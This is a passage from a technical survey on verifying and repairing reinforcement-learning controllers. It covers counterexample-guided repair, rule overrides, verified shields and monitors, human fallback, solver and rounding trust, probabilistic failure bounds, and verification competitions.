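In the third task, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Some of the 39 repaired cells lie in regions that almost no simulated runs entered. The violations there may be rare but real, or spurious results of the over-approximation. The repair makes the proof succeed in either case, but it may have changed decisions that were already safe.

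### Other ways to repair a controller

Some earlier methods correct single decisions. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) starts from one known counterexample and changes the controller's action there, while keeping the system safe on a separate set of already verified states. It requires a network structure called a two-level lattice, which lets it treat the correction as two convex optimisation problems, which computers solve efficiently. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) calculates the region of unsafe behaviour, starts new training runs there and penalises unsafe states, so for reward-trained controllers it is a form of retraining. Kresse and colleagues point out that methods of this kind consider one step at a time. To handle a car that is already too close to brake, these methods must be given the losing set or similar information about the future.

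Kresse and colleagues gave two such repair loops the exact losing set for cruise control. Both loops retrained the controller on correct actions for the failing states and safe examples of its old behaviour, and both repaired controllers eventually passed verification. But one loop changed the action in 97% of states and the other in 48%, compared with 8% for ReachECO. A third method, REASSURE, adds small patch networks to a ReLU network. It changed the action in only 1.2% of states, though it started from a safer network, and its repair is unproven because the verifier could not process the patched network.

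*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) uses one complete failing run to find which of the controller's decisions caused the failure. The method divides the controller's inputs and outputs into cells, replaces some of the decisions, and simulates the run again. A set of decisions counts as a cause if changing it can prevent the failure and changing only part of it cannot. The method needs an exact, deterministic simulator and access to the controller's inputs and outputs, but not its weights. A successful repair is guaranteed to work only from the initial state of that run.

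The care-robot paper by Lu and colleagues presents ISAR, a repair algorithm that protects behaviour that already works. ISAR divides the initial states into regions and uses a verifier to identify those from which the controller always succeeds. It then makes random changes to the weights, mostly keeping those that improve the failing regions, and penalises changes that endanger the verified ones. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the broken regions for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for Mountain Car. The regions that passed verification before the repair also passed afterwards. ISAR does not protect regions that the verifier could not prove, even if no failures were observed there.

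Repair may also become necessary when the environment changes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that has a valid barrier certificate but then faces a new, permanent obstacle. The method draws a box around the obstacle and first tries to adjust only the certificate inside it. If that fails, it adjusts the controller there too, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box. A further check ensures that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever a run crosses the box's border.

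The method succeeded on all four benchmarks with five new obstacles, usually within tens of seconds. Retraining from scratch mostly failed, and when it worked, it took 17.3 times as long on average. The locally repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

### VESPA: going back in time before retraining

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also traces violations back to earlier states, but then continues training from there. Its controllers are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. Each action therefore applies to a box of states, as in ReachECO. When the reachability analysis finds a violation, VESPA traces it back a fixed number of steps and starts half of the new training runs in the resulting region.

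The number of steps matters, as in the braking example, where training from a gap of 14 metres at 60 metres per second would teach the controller nothing about avoiding the crash. König and colleagues chose ten steps for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, after comparing several values. ReachECO finds the distance separately for each failure.

To measure the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with ordinary starting states. For CartPole, the goal was to prove the trees safe for 200 steps. The original trees were provably safe for 64 steps on average. The loop raised this average to at least 93 with counterexamples and 85 without. None of the 48 runs with counterexamples reached 200, and 40 of them ran out of memory during verification. Average reward fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without. They suspect reward fell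 because training runs ended at step 200 while the reward counted 500 steps. But the comparison runs had the same limit and lost much less reward, so the focus on difficult states probably contributed.

With counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs on Mountain Car ended with a proof that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without them. Reward rose from 84 to 92 in both versions. Counterexamples helped on both tasks, but on Mountain Car most of the improvement came from further training combined with repeated verification.

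The study also shows that a high reward is weak evidence that a controller has no rare failures. One CartPole tree had a nearly perfect score, and only 12 of 100 million random starting states led to a failure within 200 steps. A normal test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed these failures.

### Where ReachECO stops working

Pensieve and Aurora do not divide their inputs into cells, so ReachECO cannot repair them as they are. A developer would have to train a new controller of a suitable type and show that it performs as well. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which weightless controllers matched conventional networks on demanding simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid robot, but that work did not verify or repair those controllers in a closed loop.

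The method also needs reliable bounds on which states the system can reach after each action. Kresse and colleagues wrote separate bounds for each of their three tasks, drafting some with generative AI and then checking them. An error in the bounds would invalidate the proof. For video streaming, a realistic model has to allow the connection to fail at any moment, and the buffer would then run empty whatever the player does. No action would count as safe against freezes, so ReachECO would return "unknown".

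The number of variables is a third obstacle, as it is for Trainify. The cruise control task has two variables, and the other two tasks have four each. Merging boxes within a cell saves work, but Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important challenge for future work.

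## Overriding the network by rule, by shield or by a person

An override leaves the network's weights alone and replaces some of its actions before they take effect. It therefore works with any controller, including those like Pensieve and Aurora that ReachECO cannot repair. The word covers three different arrangements:

| Override | What triggers it | What replaces the network's action | What a proof can cover |
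|---|---|---|---|
| rule | the state lies in a region that an engineer has specified | a fixed action for that region | any requirement a solver can check for the network and rule together |
| shield | a model predicts that the network's action would leave a verified safe region | the action of a simpler, verified program | safety in runs of any length, if the model is right |
| person | an alarm, or the person's own judgement | whatever the person does | only claims that assume a reaction time and a range of responses |

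Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. suggest overriding a network manually, with rules that engineers write in advance. Zangooei et al. (2023) paraphrase this as "manual intervention", which could suggest that an operator watches the system, but the whiRL paper describes no such operator.

### A counterexample is a point, but a rule needs a region

The toy network violates the requirement "the output is always below 3" at the input (−3/11, −4/11). A rule that corrects the output only at this input achieves almost nothing, because inputs right next to it also violate the requirement, and the solver would return one of them as the next counterexample.

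For such a small network, the earlier case analysis gives the whole region. The output is 3 or more exactly when

2 + 2a ≤ b ≤ 4 − 8a.

Plotted against the inputs x and y, this is a pentagon with corners at about (−0.09, −0.45), (−0.15, −0.33), (−0.45, −0.27), (−0.6, −1) and (−0.2, −1). It covers about 7% of the input square. An engineer might prefer a simpler rule that applies whenever x is between −0.6 and −0.09 and y is below −0.27. This box contains every violation, but the network's output was already acceptable in about a quarter of it.

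*Enumeration* is the search for all inputs that violate a requirement. Marzari and colleagues explain that exact methods use branch and bound and return the unsafe region as a collection of shapes with flat sides. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle instead of finding just one. On larger networks, the region can split into so many shapes that the computer runs out of memory, and an engineer could hardly read the collection as a rule anyway.

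Faster methods find only part of the region. PREMAP calculates bounds on it, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling and give guarantees that hold with a certain probability. The survey's comparison shows how much of the unsafe region each method found and how long it took:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
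| CartPole, balancing a pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin, formation flying | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

The approximation error was zero for PREMAP and at most 0.5% for the other two. These results are good enough for deciding where to collect more training data, but a rule built from them would miss between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe region. An override rule instead needs an outer bound that contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones, like the box around the toy network's violations. Marzari and colleagues report that methods for calculating them exist but still scale poorly to large controllers.

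An engineer can avoid enumeration by starting from the requirement instead of the network. If Aurora must lower its rate whenever loss is heavy, the rule can lower the rate in every such state, including those where the network would have done so anyway. The rule then overrides the network more often than necessary, but nobody has to know where the network fails. This works only if the requirement specifies the right action. "Never collide" does not specify one, and as the braking example showed, by the last decision before a collision it may be too late for any action to prevent it.

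### Verifying the network and the rule together

A rule changes what the controller does, so proofs about the network alone no longer apply to the system. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest including the rule in the transition relation, and Aurora is an example of how an engineer could do this.

Let H(x) stand for heavy loss, meaning that all ten sending ratios in state x are at least 2. N(x) is the network's output, and u is the output after the override. The rule "lower the rate when loss is high" becomes

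H(x) ⇒ u = −1

¬H(x) ⇒ u = N(x).

The engineer then writes u instead of N(x) wherever the controller's output appears in the transition relation or the requirement. Solvers such as Marabou accept these formulas because they contain only linear constraints and implications. The rule adds only one case distinction per step, compared with the 48 ReLUs in each copy of Aurora.

The original network violated the requirement never to hold or raise its rate under heavy loss and low, steady delay. With the rule in place, a violation needs both H(x) and an output of zero or more, but H(x) forces the output to −1. The query is therefore UNSAT for any weights.

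Checking the network and the rule together against other requirements is more informative, because the rule can cause new failures. Suppose a faulty radio link loses half of all packets at any sending rate. The rule keeps lowering the rate, but the loss stays the same and the connection becomes extremely slow. A query for a loop in which the rate never rises would find this failure immediately, since a state with constant heavy loss can lead back to itself.

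On an ordinary congested link, loss would stop once the rate had fallen far enough, so the same loop would be spurious there. The solver cannot distinguish the two situations because Aurora's transition relation does not connect loss to the sending rate. The engineer could add that connection, or stop the rule from lowering the rate below some minimum. But the sending rate is not among Aurora's inputs, so a rule with a minimum would have to read the rate from the surrounding software, and the model would need an extra variable for it.

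The exact form of H also matters. If nine sending ratios are 2 and one is 1.9, H is false and the rule does not override the network. A rule that checks only the latest ratio avoids this problem, but it also cuts the rate after a single short burst of loss. If the search by Amir and colleagues has already found a loss level above which the network always slows down, the rule is needed only below that level.

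For Pensieve, a rule also changes which states can follow. If it replaces a high bitrate with the lowest, the next state must record the lowest as the last bitrate, and the chunk size must match. Without these constraints, the solver would examine runs that the combined system can never produce.

### A verified program as a shield

A *shield* decides whether to override by predicting the consequences of the network's action. The cruise control model from the previous section is simple enough to build one by hand. A car with a gap of p metres and a relative velocity of v needs v²/200 metres to stop closing, so its safety margin is p − v²/200. After one step of full braking, the margin is

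p + 0.1v + 0.5 − (v + 10)²/200 = p − v²/200.

Full braking therefore leaves the margin unchanged, and a car with a positive margin can always avoid a collision by braking. While the car is closing in, the shield calculates the margin that the network's action would leave. The car takes that action if the margin would be positive and brakes fully otherwise.

Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the car is closing at 60 metres per second, and the network always coasts. Coasting for one step would leave a gap of 14 metres, but the car would need 18 metres to stop closing, so the shield brakes. It has to keep braking until the gap is 2.5 metres. The car is then closing at 10 metres per second, and coasting for one more step is safe, so the network regains control.

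Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, automated the construction of such shields. Their method needs equations for how the system moves, and it uses the trained network as a guide:

1. The engineer chooses a simple form for the replacement program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables.
2. A random search adjusts the weights so that the program's actions resemble the network's, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
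3. A solver looks for an invariant, here the region where a polynomial barrier function is zero or negative.
4. If it finds none, the tool halves the region of initial states around a sample point and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, the tool picks an initial state that the proof does not cover and builds another program for it.

The result is a list of programs, each with its own invariant. In step 4, a counterexample is an initial state without a proof, and it may be safe. The loop can also run forever, because the region may keep shrinking.

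For a pendulum that has to stay upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program was −12.05η − 5.87ω. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state satisfies one of the invariants, the shield keeps the network's action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. The system therefore never leaves the verified region, however often control switches between the network and the program.

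Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. This table shows six of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
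| quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented all the failures. There is still reason to keep the network rather than run the verified program alone, because the program was slower in all 15 tasks (last two columns).

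The neural network also helped in building the programs. Zhu and colleagues never obtained a safe linear program for the pendulum when they trained it directly by reward with a tight limit on the control force, but they quickly found one when they used the network as a guide.

### When the model is wrong

A shield is only as reliable as its predictions. Suppose the car's brakes slow it by only 80 metres per second squared, instead of the 100 in the model. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the car needs 22.5 metres to avoid a crash, but the shield lets the network keep coasting the car until the gap is 20 metres, so it crashes even under full braking.

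Zhu and colleagues allow for some error by adding a bounded disturbance to the equations, so the invariant has to hold for every disturbance within the bounds. They propose estimating these bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so bounds taken from it always leave out some rare disturbances, which the proof doesn't cover.

An engineer who knows how the environment has changed can build a new shield fairly quickly. Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum heavier or longer, lengthened the pole on the cart, and put an obstacle in the self-driving car's way. The new shields took 4 to 10 minutes to build, while the networks in this experiment each took at least 25 minutes to train. The new shields prevented the failures, but the one for the car intervened about 108 times per run. These results don't show what an old shield would do after a change that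 nobody noticed.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address unnoticed changes with Justified Speculative Control. An engineer first uses a theorem prover to show that a model of the system is safe under a set of permitted actions, for example "brake at any time, but accelerate only if there is room". Two monitors then run alongside the controller. The controller monitor checks whether an action is permitted in the current state, and the model monitor checks whether the last observed change of state agrees with the model's equations.

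As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learning program may choose only permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the program reaches under this restriction is safe, even during training. After a mismatch, the restriction is no longer justified, and the program may try any action.

In the braking example, full braking should reduce the gap from 20 to 14.5 metres and the closing speed to 50 metres per second. With the weaker brakes, the measured values are 14.4 metres and 52 metres per second, so a model monitor would detect the fault after one step. But the car now needs 16.9 metres to stop, so it will crash. A monitor can detect that a proof no longer applies, but it can't restore the safety margin already lost because the model was wrong.

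Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control. Their learner used a table of action values rather than a neural network, although the theorem holds for any learning algorithm. The results table shows the outcomes from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the version with errors, the distance between the cars jumped by two units in 5% of steps.

| Learner | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
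|---|---|---|---|
| accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| accurate model, without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| with errors, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| with errors, without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes even when the model was slightly wrong. However, the restricted learner followed the other car properly from less than 4% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but by their own figures it fell behind more often, partly because many starting states that used to end in a crash now end with the car too far back.

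Another approach needs no model of the environment. Eliyahu and colleagues describe *online safety assurance*, which monitors a running controller for signs that its decisions have become unreliable and switches to a safe default policy when it finds them. They regard it as complementary to verification, because it detects trouble only after it has started, while a proof can rule out specified situations in advance.

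### When the fallback blocks progress

A safe system can still fail to do its job. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a verified fallback controller that a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built to take over when a vehicle must act to avoid an imminent collision. The team recognised that the fallback and the main controller could interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. The article gives no figures for how often this happens.

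For example, suppose a rule replaces a robot's "forward" command with "turn left" whenever an obstacle is straight ahead. After the turn the way is clear, but the target is now to the right, so the network turns right and faces the obstacle again. The robot alternates between the two turns forever. It never collides, and neither the rule nor the network would cause this loop alone.

The platoon of eight cars behaved similarly for a while. Zhu and colleagues found that after the shield corrected an unsafe action, the network often chose another unsafe action in the next step. The cars reached states that the network could handle only after a series of corrections. The invariant guarantees that the cars stay safe during such a series, but not that the series ends.

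One remedy is to verify progress for the combined system. The robot's loop consists of two states, so a liveness query with k = 3 that includes the rule would find it. This query takes about as much computation as one for the network alone. With a shield, the solver must also handle the polynomials that determine when the shield intervenes, and most verifiers for neural networks accept only linear constraints.

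Another remedy is to make the shield less cautious. In the oscillator task, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 24,000 or so were unnecessary. Invariants of higher degree can describe the safe region more closely. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the pendulum's interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. Both counts are far higher than in the main experiment, so only the difference between them is informative. For the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4% and increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%. For the eight cars, the search found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

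A developer can also change the reward so that the network rarely needs correcting, for example by training it with the shield in place and subtracting points for each intervention. Without that penalty, the network may learn to rely on the shield, since an unsafe choice doesn't lower its reward. If the penalty is too large, the network may stay so far from the boundary that it makes little progress, like the cars that lost sight of the one ahead. Zhu and colleagues did not test this because they built their shields after training.

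Fulton and Platzer tested a related reward. After a mismatch with the model, their modified learner received more reward for returning to states that the model describes. When the distance between the cars jumped in half of all steps, the reward reduced crashes from 41 to 34. At lower error rates the difference was only one or two crashes, too few to draw conclusions from.

The Johns Hopkins team verified the network itself. To make this feasible, they used safety arguments to reduce the range of inputs the solver had to check. They demonstrated the approach on a network trained to avoid aircraft collisions. After a successful proof, the network runs without a fallback that could interfere with it. But if the proof fails, the developer has an unsafe network and no fallback to replace its actions.

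### A person who takes over

When a person is the fallback, the model has to include the person. A verifier can treat an operator like any other uncertain part of the environment, by allowing a range of delays and a range of actions. In the cruise control example, suppose an alarm sounds while the car is closing at 60 metres per second, and the network keeps coasting until the driver reacts. The gap at the time of the alarm must exceed these distances:

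| Assumption about the driver | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| brakes fully at once, like the shield | 18 metres |
| brakes fully after one second | 78 metres |
| brakes at half strength after one second | 96 metres |
| brakes at half strength after two seconds | 156 metres |

To check such a claim formally, an engineer adds a state variable that counts the time since the alarm. The transition relation applies the network's action until the count reaches the longest permitted reaction time, then allows any braking between half and full strength. If the model also allows the driver to accelerate by mistake, no distance is enough, so the solver will always find a counterexample.

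The proof therefore holds only for drivers who react within the assumed time and in the assumed way. Experiments could estimate how often real drivers do, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic. The models that Eliyahu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Fulton and Platzer verified contain no human operator, so their results provide no evidence about human takeover.

A person can't supervise the individual decisions of the networked controllers. A video service makes a new choice every few seconds for every viewer, and a congestion controller decides faster than anyone can react. An operator could switch all viewers from Pensieve to a hand-written rule, but would probably do so only after average performance dropped noticeably. A fault in a narrow set of states might never cause such a drop.

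In the car, a driver who needs 96 metres to respond will also get many early alarms about situations that the controller would have handled. A designer can combine the two protections by having the alarm sound early and the shield brake if the margin is about to run out. The collision proof then depends on the shield and its model of the brakes, provided that the shield can also override the driver.

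## How far a result carries over to the deployed controller

An UNSAT answer means only that no values satisfy a particular formula. To conclude that a deployed controller meets its requirement, an engineer also has to assume that

- the network in the formula is the one that runs in the product;
- the transition relation allows everything the real environment can do;
- the solver is correct;
- the solver's arithmetic matches the hardware's.

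Counterexamples depend less on these assumptions than UNSAT answers do, because an engineer can feed a counterexample to the deployed network and see whether the forbidden output appears, but can't test an UNSAT answer this way. The main remaining doubt about a counterexample is whether the real system can reach the state it describes.

### Is it the same network?

The ReLU versions of Custard and Aurora differed visibly from the originals, but a mismatch can be much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of an annual comparison of tools that verify neural controllers together with the systems they control. In one benchmark, a controller steadies a cart by swinging a weight on a rotating arm, and the control signal is the network's output multiplied by 11. A proof that left out this multiplication would apply to a controller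 with an eleventh of the force. The spacecraft docking benchmark avoids the problem by including such conversions in the network as extra layers.

The verified model and the deployed controller can also differ in timing. Most controllers decide at fixed intervals and hold each action until the next decision, but the tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously. This leaves out the delay between decisions, during which the car in the braking example covers 6 metres at a closing speed of 60 metres per second.

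The remedy is to verify the exact file that will be deployed, along with the code that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs, and to repeat the checks after every change, including rounding the weights to make the network run faster. If developers retrain a controller daily, as Yan and colleagues did with a download-time predictor, the checks would have to finish within a day.

### Does the model cover the environment?

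The weak brakes in the previous section showed what happens when a model contains a wrong number. A model can also be wrong although its equations of motion are right. ARCH-COMP derives discrete-time versions of its benchmarks with the forward Euler method, which adds the current rate of change, multiplied by the step length, to each variable. Applied to the car, this gives

p′ = p + 0.1v

and drops the term 0.005a. If the car accelerates towards the one ahead at 100 metres per second squared, this formula overstates the gap by half a metre at each step. After four steps the error is 2 metres, enough for a proof to miss a collision. Allowing p′ to lie anywhere within half a metre of the formula's value turns the model back into an over-approximation.

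Developers who have no equations for the system's dynamics can learn a model from data. Landers and Doryab describe a method by Gupta and Hwang that trains a network to predict how the state changes. The method measures the prediction errors on data not used in training and adds an error range to every prediction, so that reachability analysis covers the whole range. But the range reflects only the situations in the data, and the errors may be larger in rare states, where counterexamples often lie.

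Monitors can check these assumptions while the system runs, as Fulton and Platzer's did. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes ModelPlex, which generates such monitors from a formal model, along with a proof that links what they observe to the original safety proof. He also suggests comparing the controller's safety margins in operation with those in simulation. A systematic difference would indicate, possibly before anything fails, that the environment has changed.

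### Is the solver right?

Solvers are large programs, and Mitsch points out that closed-loop tools require trust in a particularly large amount of code. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

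However, the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports UNSAT therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it earns the same 10 points as it would for a real proof. A high rank shows that a tool answers many queries and that other tools rarely refute it, but it doesn't show that the tool's proofs are correct.

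Among the 2026 entries, SobolBox reports UNSAT when a guided search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Agate had a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. Its rank is good evidence of its speed, but the competition does not independently check each proof.

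Certificates like those of Marabou 2.0 provide a proof that the verifier's result is correct. A small separate program can check a certificate using simple arithmetic in exact fractions, so the engineer has to trust that program instead of the larger verifier. Another tool, ACT, looks for errors in a verifier by running the network on sample inputs. If an output falls outside the bounds the verifier calculated, the bounds are wrong. This can expose a bug but can't prove that there are none.

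A correct solver can still check the wrong requirement if it misinterprets the file that specifies it. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for requirements had no common parser, so each tool interpreted the files with its own code, and the accepted syntax varied slightly between tools. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and shared parsers. It can also describe several copies of a network in one query, which is necessary for checking runs of several steps and for comparing two inputs.

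### Does the arithmetic match?

Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but hardware rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same weights.

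Rounding differences are usually tiny, but they may determine which action the controller chooses when two actions have almost equal scores. In CMARS, this could cause the same kind of large jump as a tiny change in the input.

Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance. The toy network's highest output is 4, so the requirement "the output is always below 4.00005" holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that produces an output of 4 would count as a violation, so one tool could prove the requirement while another refuted it.

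Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the forbidden range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but tools that reported UNSAT can't be penalised because of its answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

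According to its description, PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its calculations on ordinary processors, but the description doesn't include this claim for the graphics processors it can use for large networks. An engineer can also prove a stricter requirement, for example that the forbidden action's score is always at least 0.001 below the best score. The original requirement then holds for the deployed network if rounding there can never change the difference between the two scores by that much.

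### Random controllers and random faults

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" says little about a system in which chance plays a part. Suppose the car always brakes fully until the speeds match, but each braking command has a 1% chance of getting lost, in which case the car coasts for that step. If the model allows lost commands without probabilities, the solver finds a counterexample for every starting gap, because enough losses in a row always cause a crash. If the model leaves them out, every gap above 18 metres is safe at a closing speed of 60 metres per second. The actual risk varies enormously:

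| Gap at the start | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 20 metres | 4.9% |
| 25 metres | 0.12% |
| 30 metres | 0.01% |

At 20 metres, a single lost command in any of the first five steps causes a crash, while at 30 metres a crash takes at least two lost commands.

For one starting state, a program can directly calculate the probability of failure within k steps. The probability is 1 if the state is already a failure, and 0 if it isn't and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities for the possible next states with k − 1 steps left, weighted by how likely each next state is. A program can't repeat this calculation for every starting state because there are infinitely many.

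Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an algorithm called MOSAIC. It needs a controller without randomness of its own, exact equations for the environment, and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. It then works as follows:

1. It covers the starting states with boxes.
2. It splits each box into pieces in which the network always picks the same action. To do this, it adds a layer whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive elsewhere. If the bounds on this output have different signs, it halves the piece and tries again.
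3. For each piece and each possible fault, it calculates a box that contains all next states and records the probability of the fault.
4. It repeats this up to the chosen number of steps. A box that touches a failure state counts entirely as a failure.
5. A model checker calculates the highest possible probability of failure, assuming that the system is always in the worst piece of its current box.

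Bacci and Parker prove that the bound for a box is never lower than the true probability for any starting state in it. In the braking example, a box with gaps from 20 to 30 metres has a bound of at least 4.9%, because the bound must cover the worst start. Splitting the box at 25 metres could reduce the bound for the upper half to about 0.12%. MOSAIC also refines its results by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high.

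They tested it on a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a cart with four. The networks had three layers of 64 units, and each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. After 50 rounds of refinement, parts of the pendulum's starting region had a bound of zero, so no combination of these faults could cause a failure from there within seven steps, the longest horizon the team reported. The pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes, and the cart analysis took about 30 minutes and 75,000 boxes. König and colleagues tried to prove their cart controllers safe for 200 steps, but without random faults.

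If the controller picks actions at random, a box can't be divided into pieces with one action each. Landers and Doryab report that Bacci and Parker later extended their approach to such controllers with a more sophisticated abstraction. One natural way to get a bound is to use a range of probabilities for each action. For example, if Pensieve picks the lowest bitrate with a probability between 45% and 55% everywhere in a region, the chance of eight such choices in a row is at most 0.55⁸, or 0.8%. If the actual probability is 50%, the chance is 0.4%, so the bound is valid but about twice the true value.

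### A bound is different from an estimate

Random simulation estimates the probability of failure averaged over starting states. If 1,000 runs produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that this average is below 0.3% for starting states chosen in the same way. In the braking example, gaps spread evenly between 20 and 30 metres give an average risk of about 1%, but the risk at 20 metres is nearly five times as high. A sound bound covers the worst starting state and holds with certainty if the model is right, whereas a simulation estimate has a known probability of being wrong even then.

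The bound may be far too high. MOSAIC calculates no lower bound, so a result of 40% could come from a dangerous controller or just from large boxes. Bacci and Parker list lower bounds as future work.

Both kinds of figure depend on the assumed fault probabilities. The table above assumes that lost commands are independent. If one lost command raises the chance of losing the next to 50%, the risk at 30 metres is at least 0.5% instead of 0.01%.

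Newer methods mostly give up some certainty to handle larger networks. According to Marzari and colleagues, early methods for single decisions, such as PROVEN, needed restrictive assumptions about the distribution of input noise. PT-LiRPA, published in 2025, bounds the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular kind of noise. The competition tool NNV now includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. This method scales better to large networks, but its results are guaranteed only with a certain probability.

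Guarantees for single decisions weaken quickly over a run. If each decision has at most a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in 100 is at most 10%. For 1,000 decisions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Requirements are also harder to write for real settings. A robot in a real building would need a specification method that handles both randomness and incomplete observations. Manganaris and colleagues found a few methods for each, but none that handle both.

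### How large the networks can be

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the 30 benchmarks contained 553 networks and 3,618 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again. This selection shows the range:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
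|---|---|---|---|
| stability of neural controllers | fully connected | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| computer systems, including video bitrates | fully connected and convolutional | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| small vision transformers | convolution and attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
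| VGGNet16, image classification | convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 |

The table shows what the organisers asked the tools to do, and a tool may fail on many queries in a benchmark it enters. Network size is also a poor measure of how hard verification is. Queries about image classifiers typically concern small changes to one picture. A requirement such as Aurora's covers a wide range of conditions, which usually makes a network of the same size harder to verify.

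Networks in a closed loop are much smaller. Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP in 2026. CORA, which uses reachability analysis, proved 14 of 23 requirements, disproved seven and left two undecided. Some of its results were:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 seconds | proved | 33 seconds |
| robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 seconds | proved | 412 seconds |
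| robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 seconds | proved | 2.3 seconds |
| spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 seconds | undecided | 95 seconds |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which made it about 180 times faster to verify. For docking, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets kept growing until they were useless. CORA also proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after Sasaki and colleagues had cut the starting region to 40% of its length in each of four variables, leaving less than 3% of the original region.

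These figures are weaker evidence about reward-trained controllers than they might seem. The docking and navigation controllers learned from reward, but many of the others learned to imitate an existing controller. Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open problem.

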